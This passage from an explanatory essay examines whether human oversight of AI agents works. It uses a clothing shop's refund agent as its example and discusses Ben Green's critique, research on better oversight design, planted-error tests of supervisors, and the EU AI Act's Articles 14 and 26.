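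The experiment had no human supervisors, so its results may not apply to offices. Still, the clothing shop plans to divide the clerks' old work between an agent, some software, the warehouse and several people. Each could do its part correctly without anyone checking that customers get the right amount. Telling everyone to look out for problems didn't work for the agents in the experiment, so the shop should name one person to follow some refunds from claim to payment, with the authority to change any step.

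### Does a human supervisor make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. The requirement then legitimises faulty systems, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the person overseeing the system, and both the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

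The supervisor with 45 seconds for each refund, for example, would approve most of what the agent proposed, and when a customer complained, the shop could truthfully reply that a person had checked the decision. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making the same point, in a comment on automated bans of email accounts, about overseers who "are on a tight schedule".

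Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the oversight they propose. Under his proposal, the public could then review that justification and reject it.

Others reply that oversight fails because organisations design it badly, and that they could design it better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines how the system's design, the person supervising it and their surroundings help or hinder supervision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that some supervision can happen when the system isn't running. One person can correct individual decisions as they come up, while another studies weeks of results and has the system changed. The researchers would judge both kinds of supervision by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

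That second kind of supervision answers part of Green's objection. In ten hours, the same person could either spend 45 seconds on every refund or do 40 full audits. With the audits, they would stop fewer bad payments on the day but would have a much better chance of noticing that the agent was making the same mistake every week. This does little for the customer whose refund went wrong in the meantime, and it wouldn't be acceptable where one error can ruin a life.

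Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They offer a framework and worked examples, but no trial showing that supervisors who follow it catch more errors. Until there is more such evidence, Green seems right that whoever relies on a supervisor should have to show that the supervision works.

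A deployer can cheaply test whether a supervisor catches the agent's mistakes. The shop could tell the supervisor that it sometimes plants wrong decisions, then slip 40 into a month of the agent's proposals and block those payments itself, so that none go through even if approved. If the supervisor stops 36, the approval step is worth keeping. If they stop only ten, they are approving most of the wrong decisions, and the shop should either give them fewer cases or spend the hours on audits.

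### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will soon require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that pays clothing refunds probably wouldn't count, but one that screens job applicants would.

Suppliers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the system's decisions and stop it safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

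The organisation using the system also has a duty, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses a criticism in *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which found that the draft law contained little about the overseers' own responsibilities.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

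Article 14 requires that a person be able to overrule the system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors that person must catch. A company could meet much of the article's requirements with good screens, a training course and a stop button, even if its supervisor approves nearly everything. The article also doesn't require the company to keep enough staff to do the work by hand. At the clothing shop, the stop button would halt the agent in a second, but someone else would then have to take on 80 hours of refund decisions a week.
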